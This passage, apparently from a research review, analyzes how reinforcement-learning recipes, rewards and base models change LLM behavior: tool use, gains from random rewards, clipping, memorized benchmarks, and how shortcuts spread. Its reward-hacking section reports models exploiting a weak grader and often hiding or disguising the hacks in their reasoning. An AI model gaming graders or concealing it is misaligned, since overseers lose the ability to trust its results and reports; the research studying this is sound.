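The two columns seem to come from different tests. Both runs began from the same checkpoint, but that checkpoint produced 0.63 self-correction phrases per attempt in the first comparison and 19.7 in the second. The first comparison used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while the example given for the second is a financial research task. Each column is a fair before-and-after comparison, but the difference between the columns may be partly due to the tests.

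After training on the contest problems, the agent made more tool calls on the bugs, and the extra work was mostly useful. Of 100 tasks, 18 went from failing to passing, and one went the other way. Across three attempts per task, the success rate rose from 19% to 33%, even though it fell from 65% to 54% among attempts that finished without an error or timeout. The overall rate rose because many more attempts finished. Dividing it by the rate for finished attempts gives a completion rate of about 29% before training and 61% afterwards.

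Later in the same run, however, the average reward fell from about 0.51 to below 0.15, as roughly 80% of the attempts timed out. The agent used far more turns and thinking tokens but made fewer tool calls. Raoof and colleagues released a checkpoint from before the collapse. In the run on freelance jobs, the reward rose steadily from 0.54 to 0.73.

The researchers suggest that the contest problems encouraged exploration because the model solved about half of them and improved only slowly, so trying harder was the main way to earn more reward. They attribute the collapse to the same pressure. This is plausible, but the two task sets also differ in subject, length and grader, and the behavioral analysis covers only one run of each. In the main text, the researchers describe the contest-trained agent as having adopted a "compact" way of working, which is hard to reconcile with the longer attempts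 in the appendix.

### The same reinforcement learning after different examples

Supervised examples can determine how much tool use remains after reinforcement learning. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can interpret images, one tool to zoom in on part of an image and another to run Python code. They prepared three sets of 2,000 examples, with similar total lengths but different numbers of tool calls. The same tool-free examples made up a quarter of each set.

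After fine-tuning on one of these sets, each model went through the same 32 updates of GRPO, which rewarded only a correct final answer and allowed at most eight tool calls. The table compares the models before and after this stage on 6,431 questions about charts, math and images. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Tool calls per example | Accuracy | Questions with a tool call | Calls on those questions | Calls per question overall |
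|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.3% → 67.7% | 67.7% → 75.0% | 1.2 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.0 |
| Two or three | 47.4% → 67.7% | 58.5% → 20.8% | 4.0 → 3.0 | 2.3 → 0.6 |
| Four or more | 43.5% → 66.2% | 50.6% → 5.4% | 5.6 → 6.3 | 2.8 → 0.3 |

The three models were within 1.5 points of each other in accuracy, but one used tools on three quarters of the questions and another on about one in twenty. The model whose examples contained the most tool calls made the fewest overall after reinforcement learning, but it still averaged more than six calls on the questions where it used tools. How often a model starts using tools is therefore separate from how long it continues, and an average over all questions combines the two.

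Hu and colleagues explain the decline with a simplified model of training. Let I be the share of rollouts on a question that use a tool, C the accuracy of those rollouts, and D the accuracy of the rest. If training does nothing but make correct rollouts more likely and wrong ones less likely, then tool use changes at the rate:

I × (1 − I) × (C − D)

If half of the rollouts use a tool and succeed 40% of the time, while the others succeed 60% of the time, the share of rollouts that use a tool changes at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.2), or −0.05. Tool use declines, although both kinds of rollout can become more accurate in the meantime.

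The starting accuracies fit this account. Before reinforcement learning, the model whose examples contained the most tool calls scored 20 points lower with tools available than when answering directly. The gap was 15 points for the middle model and less than 1 point for the one-call model. The two models with the larger gaps later gave up most of their tool use. However, the formula treats each question separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for every question and can stop using tools even where they would help.

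The researchers suspect that the tools were so harmful at first because the model had seen too little reasoning before each call. The sets had similar total lengths, so examples with more calls had less room for reasoning, which averaged 161 tokens before each call in the set with the most calls and 623 in the one-call set. To test this explanation, they selected 320 examples with especially long reasoning per call from the set with the most calls, and repeated them to keep the amount of training about the same.

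Across three seeds, this selection raised average accuracy after reinforcement learning from 67.5% to 69.6%. In the main run, access to tools raised the accuracy of the model trained on the selected examples by 1.2 points but lowered the original model's by 2.7 points. With tools disabled, the two models were almost equally accurate.

Part of the gain came from other features of the selected examples. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, call counts and lengths reached 68.4%, compared with 69.8% for the selected examples in the same run. That gap isn't much larger than the variation between seeds. In a more direct test, the researchers cut the middle out of the reasoning before each call, and accuracy fell by about 2 points.

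Training on better examples didn't prevent an early drop in tool use. In a longer run, the model trained on the selected examples used tools on 58% of questions at the start, 5% after 32 updates and 19% after 64. The original model used them on 0.1% of questions after 64 updates. If the run had ended at 32 updates, tool use would have appeared to be dying out in both models.

Long examples aren't harmful in themselves. In a supervised experiment without reinforcement learning, Raoof and colleagues compared training on records of at least five turns with training on a random selection with the same total number of tokens. Training on the longer records raised the average score on three agent tests from 14.5% to 18.0%.

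### Rewarding tool calls directly

Developers sometimes reward the model for using a tool. R1-Searcher's first training stage rewards searches, and Moonshot similarly gives a bonus for creating subagents. In the simplified model above, a bonus b for every rollout that uses a tool changes the last term to C + b − D. If accuracy is 40% with the tool and 60% without it, a bonus of 0.3 is enough to make tool use grow even though it leads to more wrong answers.

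Giving the bonus only for correct answers is safer. The last term then becomes C × (1 + b) − D. With the same figures, a bonus of 0.3 gives 0.52 − 0.6, so tool use still declines. The bonus would have to exceed 0.5 for tool use to increase. But on questions that every rollout answers correctly, even a tiny bonus can train the model to make unnecessary calls, for the same reason that small style rewards can have outsized effects.

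Research on visual tools gives some reason for caution about counting calls. Hu and colleagues cite *Diversity over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) for the finding that calling tools often doesn't necessarily improve reasoning. They also describe work by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) that distinguishes between errors a visual tool corrects, errors it introduces, and improvement unrelated to the tool. This distinction matters for models such as the one trained on one-call examples, which used tools on 75% of questions after reinforcement learning but was 67.7% accurate with or without them.

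Hu and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judge individual tool calls. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the selected examples interpreted and used the results of its code correctly 71% of the time on one math test, compared with 42% for the original model. A bonus for calling the tool wouldn't reward this skill, because the model gets the bonus before reading the result.

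### How limits affect what agents learn

Every one of these experiments limits how long an agent can work, but reaching the limit has different consequences.

| Experiment | Limit during training | Reward on reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|
| *ASTRA* | 32 turns or about 49,000 response tokens | credit for sub-tasks already solved |
| Jayadas and colleagues | 10 turns or 8,192 tokens | 0 without an answer |
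| Raoof and colleagues | 30 minutes, with no cap on turns | 0 |
| Hu and colleagues | eight tool calls or 8,192 tokens | 0 without a correct answer |

In *ASTRA*'s recall-only run, an agent lost nothing by continuing until the limit, which helps explain why the number of turns rose so sharply. In the search experiment, the limit instead led agents to finish, provided that finishing could earn a reward. The same limit can therefore allow or discourage long runs, depending on the reward for an unfinished attempt.

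A tight token limit may also explain why the 0.8B search agents mostly reduced their searches during training, while the *Search-R1* and *DeepResearcher* agents increased theirs. Most of the smaller agents' rollouts were already running out of tokens when training began, which left little room for more searches. With a larger budget, some of those rollouts might have found the answer.

Time limits make results depend on hardware. Raoof and colleagues note that an attempt that takes ten minutes with an 8B model may take an hour with a slower 32B model, even if both need the same number of turns. They therefore multiplied the time allowed by 2 for 8B models and by 16 for 32B models, up to two hours. Without such an adjustment, the larger model would seem more likely to get stuck because it runs more slowly.

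Comparing accuracy with the number of tool calls doesn't reliably show when an agent should have stopped. For all three rewards in the search experiment, accuracy peaked at two searches and fell after that. But most of the rollouts with the highest counts had run out of budget and automatically scored zero, and the smaller decline between two and four searches may only mean that harder questions need more searching. To find out whether a third search helps, researchers would have to have the same agent answer the same questions with and without it.

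## What the base model contributes

Most of the experiments so far kept the starting checkpoint fixed and changed the recipe. Researchers can also apply the same recipe to several base models. If only some of them change, the recipe alone can't be the cause, and the others may lack something the training depends on. The most extreme test uses a reward that contains no information.

### Random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

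*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with GRPO and varied only the reward between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the reference answer | +29.1 points |
| Majority vote | the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | a common answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
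| Random | a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | any answer inside the required box | +13.8 |

Random rewards, which did not depend on the answer, produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. They also produced gains when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%. At 0%, nothing changed, because every rollout had the same reward.

Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight other models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The OLMo-2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained substantially only from correct rewards. The Llama models generally stayed the same or got worse with incorrect and random rewards.

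### How clipping could produce the gain

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so when rewards are random, about half of the answers get a negative advantage. If most answers are correct, most of the penalized ones would be too. Averaged over many rollouts, a random reward raises each answer's probability as much as it lowers it, so random rewards don't help merely because most of the rewarded answers are correct.

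Shao and colleagues suggest that the push comes from clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update may go. In their setup, the model generates a batch of rollouts and then makes eight updates from it. Let R be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. With the usual limit of 0.2, clipping works as follows:

1. A positive advantage raises the token's probability until R reaches 1.2, and then has no further effect.
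2. A negative advantage lowers the probability until R reaches 0.8, and then has no further effect.
3. While R is between 0.8 and 1.2, random positive and negative advantages cancel on average.
4. If R rises above 1.2, only negative advantages still act, so the average push is downward. If R falls below 0.8, only positive ones act, and the average push is upward.

Clipping pulls a token's probability back toward its earlier value, but it restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones. For a token that starts at a probability of 0.02, the downward push begins at 0.024. For a token that starts at 0.85, it would begin at 1.02, which is impossible to reach. Likely tokens can therefore become more likely while unlikely ones stay rare, so the model does more of what it already tends to do.

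Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, tends to write Python code while solving math problems. It has no way to run the code, so it also writes the output it expects. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with about 28% for the rest. (The paper also gives 29% and 35% for the rest, but only 28% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of both kinds of answer had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, an increase equal to roughly half of the observed gain.

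Shao and colleagues also got models to write more code without training, by starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6 points and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.4. Writing code is therefore a cause of the math model's higher accuracy. It isn't the only cause, since the incorrect reward raised the MATH-500 score just as much when answers containing Python earned nothing. A reward for avoiding repetition also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models.

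The evidence that clipping itself is responsible is weaker. Without clipping, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on average, but some runs still reached high accuracy. Two of the three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so the model had less opportunity to change. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the original paper, but the abstract of their February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

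In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025; not the STILL-3 group) dispute the claim that clipping provides a useful learning signal. They derive an upper bound on its effect and conclude that the effect is too small. In their analysis, clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable but not necessarily more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model. They suggest that a strong model produces few wrong answers, so a random reward reinforces fewer mistakes.

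Reasoning in code isn't necessary for gains from spurious rewards either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that these rewards helped Llama on two types of task, Operation and Counterfactual, where it almost never used code before or after training.

### Memorized problems and low starting scores

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have seen the test. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue.

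| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the MATH-500 problem word for word | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| Gave the right answer to the incomplete problem | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Completed a problem from a newer test word for word | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B filled in the missing parts too often to have been guessing, so the problems were almost certainly in its pretraining data. It also completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems, but none from AIME 2025. This matches where spurious rewards helped most. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised the AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points, while on AIME 2025 every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

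Wu and colleagues then generated five- and ten-step arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length and tested it on another 300. Because the answers often have many decimals, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded on the longer problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never beat its own best of 16, even with correct rewards, so the base model matters even when the reward is informative.

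This account is compatible with the clipping account, since Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain how random rewards bring out memorized answers. The tokens of a memorized answer already have high probabilities, so training can raise them further without reaching clipping's upper limit. On the ten-step problems, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, and clipping keeps it between roughly 0.4 and 0.6.

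Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's gains come from memorization rather than mathematical strength. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because long decimal arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more ways than being new to the model. For example, writing Python without running it may help with a geometry problem but be useless for a ten-step calculation. Shao and colleagues also found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't do by recalling answers alone.

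Another possible explanation for the gain from random rewards is that the starting score was too low. Shao and colleagues found that the model's score before reinforcement learning depended heavily on the prompt. It scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt but 68.8% with a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin, close to the 70.8% it reached after training on random rewards. Zeng and colleagues, who trained the SimpleRL-Zoo models, measured 63.6% for the same starting model, which would reduce the gain to about 7 points. Chandak and colleagues put *Spurious Rewards* first in their list of papers with questionable starting scores. Much of the gain from random rewards may therefore have come from making the model less dependent on a suitable prompt.

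### Does more pretraining change the response?

Llama and Qwen differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. Successive checkpoints from one model's pretraining are easier to compare because they share an architecture and size. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. Its developer pretrained it mostly on web text, then on a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused data in a stage called mid-training.

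In one experiment, two checkpoints were trained on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. One checkpoint was from the end of the web-text stage, and the other was from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. The test problems were newly generated arithmetic word problems, and each row of the table summarizes 16 runs.

| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Mean gain | Best final score |
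|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of web-text stage | End of web-text stage | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of web-text stage | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of web-text stage | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of rollouts. Both checkpoints trained on the same answers, so this can't be because fewer of the later one's wrong answers were rewarded by chance. But the averages depend on a few lucky runs. In the second row, the run that reached 80% accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points. The difference is more convincing with the rollouts from mid-training, where no single run contributes that much.

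Mao and colleagues also trained checkpoints on their own rollouts, comparing correct with random rewards. Very early in pretraining, neither reward helped. At the end of the web-text stage, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random ones 4.3. Early in mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, because four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. But the effect was unreliable across 12 mid-training checkpoints, where the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. This inconsistency may be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit from random rewards in OLMo-2.

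In another experiment, the researchers started from a later mid-training checkpoint and replaced the training questions with random tokens. The best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, but the score never rose above 23% without it. The model can't have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards, so training must have made it use an existing ability more reliably. Mao and colleagues note that the change could be as superficial as a better way of choosing tokens.

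Wang and colleagues' OctoThinker project gave Llama models this kind of extra pretraining. According to Wu and colleagues, mid-training on high-quality math text substantially improved the models both before and after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found something similar in a smaller Llama model. Because these models also started with higher scores, their higher scores after reinforcement learning don't by themselves mean that they respond better to it. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints provide clearer evidence. Both scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning, but their best runs with the same correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%. Further pretraining can therefore change how a model responds to reinforcement learning even when it hasn't yet changed the model's score.

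Each explanation for the gains from random rewards now has some support and at least one result it can't explain:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens existing habits | code use rises in Qwen2.5-Math; no average gain without clipping | large gains in some runs without clipping |
| The model memorized the test | little gain on AIME 2025 or new arithmetic | gains on newly generated problems in OLMo-2 |
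| Strong models have fewer errors to reinforce | rollouts from the better OLMo-2 checkpoint helped both learners more | different responses to identical rollouts |
| The starting score was too low | other prompts raise the untrained score by 6 to 19 points | different responses of two OLMo-2 checkpoints |

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The explanations can also all be partly right. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, memorization and the low starting score probably account for much of the gain. In OLMo-2, the state of the checkpoint has an effect that neither memorization nor a low starting score explains.

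### One simple recipe on ten base models

With correct rewards, the choice of base model affects how much scores improve more than whether they improve. *SimpleRL-Zoo* raised each of its ten base models' average score on six math tests by 9 to 22 points. The changes in reasoning varied much more between models, according to GPT-4o's labels for behaviors such as verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach) and enumeration (going through the cases).

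| Base model | Average score | Change in reasoning during training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% → 18.6% | little; many outputs became incoherent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | verification and enumeration three to four times as common |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | verification and enumeration three to four times as common |
| Mistral-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | verification and backtracking from almost none to about 50% |
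| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5% → 36.1% | dividing a problem into subgoals four to five times as common |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | little; these behaviors were common from the start |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | little; these behaviors were common from the start |

This recipe does little to encourage self-checking in Qwen2.5-7B but much more in Mistral-24B, so testing only one of them would give a misleading picture of the recipe's general effect. Llama's gains also varied by test. More than half of its average improvement came from the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, where its score rose from 39.7% to 79.2%. On MATH-500, it rose only from 13.6% to 23.0%.

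Answers grew longer in every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the ten tested. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, they went from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200. The cause of the added length varied between models. Mistral-7B often hit the length limit while producing gibberish in several languages, whereas in most of the others, answers that ended normally also became longer.

The recipe varied slightly between models. Zeng and colleagues used simpler prompts for four of the weaker models and matched the difficulty of the problems to each model's ability, because training failed when the problems were too hard. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from the prompts or problems. The need for these adjustments also confirms that a set of problems that works for one base model can be useless for another.

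### Reward hacking in four models

The same pattern appears in reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on 1,461 difficult programming problems, using 500 steps of GRPO and a grader with three known weaknesses. To count hacks, they ran each program again under a stricter grader not used in training. A submission counted as a hack only if it contained an exploit for one of the three weaknesses, passed the weak grader and failed the strict one.

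In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the exploits. In the other, the models first read synthetic documents about how the testing software works, and the prompt didn't mention hacking. All four models learned to exploit the grader in both versions. Prohibiting hacking in the prompt delayed and reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

The models differed in how they hacked and in what they wrote about it. The table shows the version with synthetic documents.

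| Model | Preferred exploit | Hacks that the reasoning hid or presented as legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | exploit A, later and less often | about 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | exploit B | about 30% |
| Gemma-3-12B | exploit A | nearly 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | exploit A | nearly 100% |

Nothing in the reward encouraged the models to hide their hacks. A person reading the reasoning would often notice the hacks of some models trained with the same recipe but almost always miss those of others. A language model did the labeling, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain a difference this large. The Qwen models also wrote the expected test answers into some of their programs, which the strict grader didn't catch, so the count of known exploits understates their cheating.

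Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated in *Countdown-Code*, even after seeing examples of cheating. *Checking the Checkers* uses that result to argue that a model's existing tendencies determine whether it finds an exploit. But in the coding experiment, with different tasks and information about the testing software, Llama-3.1-8B learned to hack like the other models, so such resistance can depend on the recipe. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which change mattered, but they do show that Llama-3.1-8B does not resist reward hacking in every setting.

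### Varying the tasks and the starting model

In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images, varying both the training tasks and the starting model. Their full recipe has 600,000 training examples in six categories, including charts, science and math, and finding or counting objects. They tested the resulting models on 30 benchmarks.

Training on science and math questions led to more backtracking, while training on finding objects reduced it and encouraged a direct search of the image. Training on only one category transferred poorly to the others. The choice of data within a category also mattered. On the science and math benchmarks, the researchers' selection of data added 4.6 points, while a random selection from all the candidate datasets lowered the score by 0.2. The proportions of the categories mattered less. Four different mixes improved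 Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct by an average of 4.8 to 5.8 points.

The starting model affected the size of the gain more. With the full recipe, the five models that already had post-training improved by 2.9 to 5.4 points, and the one base model improved by 12.9. The scores before training in this table were calculated from the reported gains.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 60.1 | 73.0 |
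| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 62.3 | 65.8 |

The two Qwen3.5 models were 11.4 points apart before this training and 1.4 points apart afterwards. The recipe raised the base model's score by 12.9 points, slightly more than Alibaba's own post-training had. The Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B also ended up close together after training, at 66.1 and 65.8 points, but about 7 to 9 points below the Qwen3.5 models. The final score therefore depended more on the underlying model than on which version of it the researchers started from.

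These results don't show whether tasks or base models influence behavior more. The comparison between base models measures accuracy, while the clearest effect of the tasks was on reasoning style. Settling this would require training several base models on each task category separately and measuring how each resulting model reasons.

### What a comparison on one base can show

The size and even the direction of a difference between two sibling models may depend on the base model they share, an effect statisticians call an interaction. A natural experiment comparing siblings is still valid, but its conclusion is limited to the base model on which the recipes ran. This matters here because so many of the public siblings descend from Qwen2.5.

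The gain from correct rewards minus the gain from random rewards is a rough estimate of how much the grader's information contributed. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, this is 29.1 − 21.4, or about 8 points. For OLMo-2 at the end of the web-text stage, it is 79.5 − 4.3, or about 75 points. The tests differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that a gain on one model can be misleading. A new reward could add 20 points on Qwen2.5-Math and still be no better than a random one.

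Shao and colleagues tested two published methods on ten models. One rewards answers that match the model's own majority answer, and the other trains on a single problem. Both consistently helped Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did nothing for Llama or OLMo-2.

A change to a recipe can help one base model and hurt another. When Shao and colleagues stopped rewarding answers that contained Python, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The same change turned a loss into a gain of 8.9 points for OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of OLMo-2. That model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of its answers with code were right, compared with 40% of those without.

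## Theories of which behaviors training amplifies

A common explanation for why one recipe affects two base models differently is that reinforcement learning amplifies the behaviors a model already shows, in proportion to how much reward they bring. A rare behavior can become dominant if it is always rewarded, but a behavior that never occurs can't be rewarded at all. Several groups have turned this idea into equations, but disagree about how fast a behavior spreads and how much the starting point matters.

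### A shortcut that starts at 1%

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 1% of its rollouts and works honestly in the other 99%. The shortcut always earns a reward of 1, and the honest method earns it half the time. The simplest update rule is:

new share = old share × (the behavior's average reward / the average reward of all rollouts)

A developer can keep only the rewarded rollouts and train the next version of the model to imitate them. If 1% of rollouts use a shortcut that is always rewarded, and the rest use an honest method that is rewarded half the time, the average reward at the start is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. After one round of training, the shortcut's share rises on average to 0.01 × 1 / 0.505, or about 2%. Because the shortcut is rewarded twice as often, each round doubles its odds against the honest method. Its share reaches 7.5% after three rounds, 56% after seven and 91%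 after ten.

GRPO doesn't follow exactly this rule. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, works with a model in which each behavior has its own parameter, and a behavior's probability is proportional to the exponential of that parameter. In each step, the parameter changes in proportion to:

(the behavior's share) × (its average reward − the average reward of all rollouts)

A rare behavior gets only a small update, even if it earns a high reward, because few rollouts contain it. The table shows how long the shortcut takes to reach various shares under each rule. The two time scales use different units, so times can be compared only within a column.

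| Shortcut's share | Imitating successes (rounds) | Geodesic's rule (steps × learning rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 51 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 95 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 108 |
| 90% | 9.8 | 121 |

The shortcut comes to dominate under both rules, but under Geodesic's rule the hack rate takes almost as long to rise from 1% to 2% as from 2% to 50%. A developer who stopped training at 90 on that scale would find a hack rate of about 7% and might think the recipe was fairly safe.

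Both calculations keep the rewards fixed. If the honest method came to succeed 95% of the time, the shortcut's odds would grow by only about 5% per round under the first rule. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that easier problems kept Phi-4-mini from returning to tampering. But in *SimHack*, a model's hack rate before training predicted the onset of hacking poorly, so the starting share alone isn't enough to predict which behavior will grow. It would be strong evidence against the account if researchers measured both the share and the reward of each behavior and still couldn't predict this. The account also predicts no consistent change under random rewards, which reward every behavior equally on average, so the gains in Qwen2.5-Math need an additional explanation, such as clipping bias.

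### Choosing among existing patterns

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to reasoning. (They aren't the Chen and Li who dispute the clipping account.) In their analysis, a model first picks a reasoning pattern, such as checking every step, and then reaches a correct answer with a probability that depends on the pattern. They assume that training changes how often the model picks each pattern but not how well the pattern works.

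One study examined which solution patterns training amplifies by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on number puzzles and long sums. It used DeepSeek-V3 to sort the puzzle solutions into patterns and sorted the sum solutions by their number of lines. It measured each pattern's success rate by giving a model the beginning of a solution that followed the pattern and letting the model finish. Training shifted the model toward the more successful patterns. The success rates of the individual patterns stayed about the same in some tasks, most clearly in the number puzzles.

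If training includes a KL penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting checkpoint, their theory gives the best possible compromise between reward and penalty:

final share ∝ starting share × exp(success rate / β)

In the shortcut example, this multiplies the shortcut's odds by exp(0.5 / β). With β = 0.1, the factor is about 148 and the shortcut's share rises to 60%. With β = 0.001, which Chen and colleagues describe as typical, its share rises to practically 100%. When the penalty is weak, the starting shares therefore have almost no effect on the optimum, but a real run may stop long before reaching it.

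How long that takes depends on the success rates of the other patterns. Training moves quickly toward the best pattern if the model's overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every other pattern. If the second-best pattern also beats the average, it can grow at the expense of the best one for a long time. In one example, the best pattern starts with a 5% share and the second-best with 70%. The delay can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer. An exploit that always succeeds could therefore stay rare for thousands of steps while a fairly successful honest method spreads. A supervised stage can shorten the delay by raising the exploit's starting share. This is one possible explanation for the *Countdown-Code* result that about 190 cheating examples led to widespread hacking.

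Chen and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size, on number theory, geometry, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench. QwQ mostly used the patterns with which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had been most accurate. This agrees with the theory but tests only half of it, because the interface they used didn't show QwQ's reasoning and they couldn't measure how well each pattern worked in QwQ. Its patterns may have improved as well. The problems were also narrow, and the number theory set was 32 variants of a single question.

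Their comparison at 7 billion parameters has another weakness: they treat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the "before" version of the SimpleRL-Zoo model, but Zeng and colleagues trained that model from the base version. Both models were trained separately from the same base, so the differences between them include the effects of everything Alibaba did to make the Instruct version.

Pattern selection would explain the narrower range of solutions that Matsutani and colleagues found after reinforcement learning. It fits the Mistral model less well, because that model kept a large lead over its base even with many attempts per problem. In *PRIOR*, too, the model trained on one-call examples gained 8 points of accuracy while its tool use changed little, so the gain can't have come mainly from a shift between using tools and not using them.

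A behavior that was common after training but impossible for the starting model would refute the theory, but it is hard to show that a behavior was impossible rather than just rare. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million rollouts, enough for a one-in-a-million behavior to appear several times. It is more practical to measure how much of an accuracy gain comes from using better patterns and how much comes from executing the same patterns better.

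### Traits that nobody rewarded

Selection can also change behaviors that earn nothing themselves. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For any trait that we can score from the prompt and the response, such as length:

change in the average trait = covariance of (growth factor, trait score)

A response's growth factor is its probability after the update divided by its probability before. If responses with higher trait scores tend to have higher growth factors, the average trait score rises, whether or not the trait caused the reward.

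Suppose shortcut rollouts in the earlier example take 200 tokens and honest ones take 1,000. The average length starts at 992 tokens and falls to about 270 after ten rounds of imitating successes, although the reward never depended on length. Someone comparing this model with one trained from the same base model without the loophole could easily mistake the difference in length for the effect of a length penalty.

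Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the options. Only correct answers earned a reward. The researchers trained separate copies with suggestions that were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, using three seeds for each. They then measured how often a wrong suggestion changed the answer. The copies trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion.

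This is an example of an environment changing behavior while the checkpoint and reward stay the same. The small model presumably got more reward by following suggestions than by relying on its own arithmetic. The same mechanism could explain why training on contest problems made one agent call more tools, while training on freelance jobs made another agent built on the same model call fewer.

The estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured changes, but this doesn't confirm a theory of training, because for traits like these the equation is true by definition and only its estimates can be wrong. The equation also requires the model's probabilities after the update, so it accounts for changes that have already happened. The claim that a particular trait hitchhiked is easier to refute. For example, the explanation of the tool-using agent would be wrong if contest rollouts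 with more tool calls didn't become more likely during training.

### Starting conditions and chance

Geodesic's toy model focuses on behaviors that the reward doesn't distinguish. It has three actions, two of which earn the same high reward. The more common of these two gets larger updates, which make it even more common. Geodesic proves that the ratio of the more common action to the less common one always grows.

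Real training estimates each update from a limited number of rollouts, so which action it comes to favor can depend on chance. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with the two actions exactly balanced ended up favoring different actions. Outcomes varied more with small batches and high learning rates.

Geodesic also considers a faithful method that earns an average reward of 0.8 and a hack that earns 1. If both start out equally likely, the model learns to hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the model learns the faithful method first and turns to hacking only after much more training. Under this theory, the model always ends up favoring the action with the highest reward, so a good starting point only delays the hacking. Khursheed and colleagues similarly found that character training delayed harmful answers but did not prevent them.

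This simplified model covers one task, keeps the rewards fixed and gives each action its own parameter, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every behavior. Geodesic describes its simulations as aids to intuition, not proof that language models behave this way.

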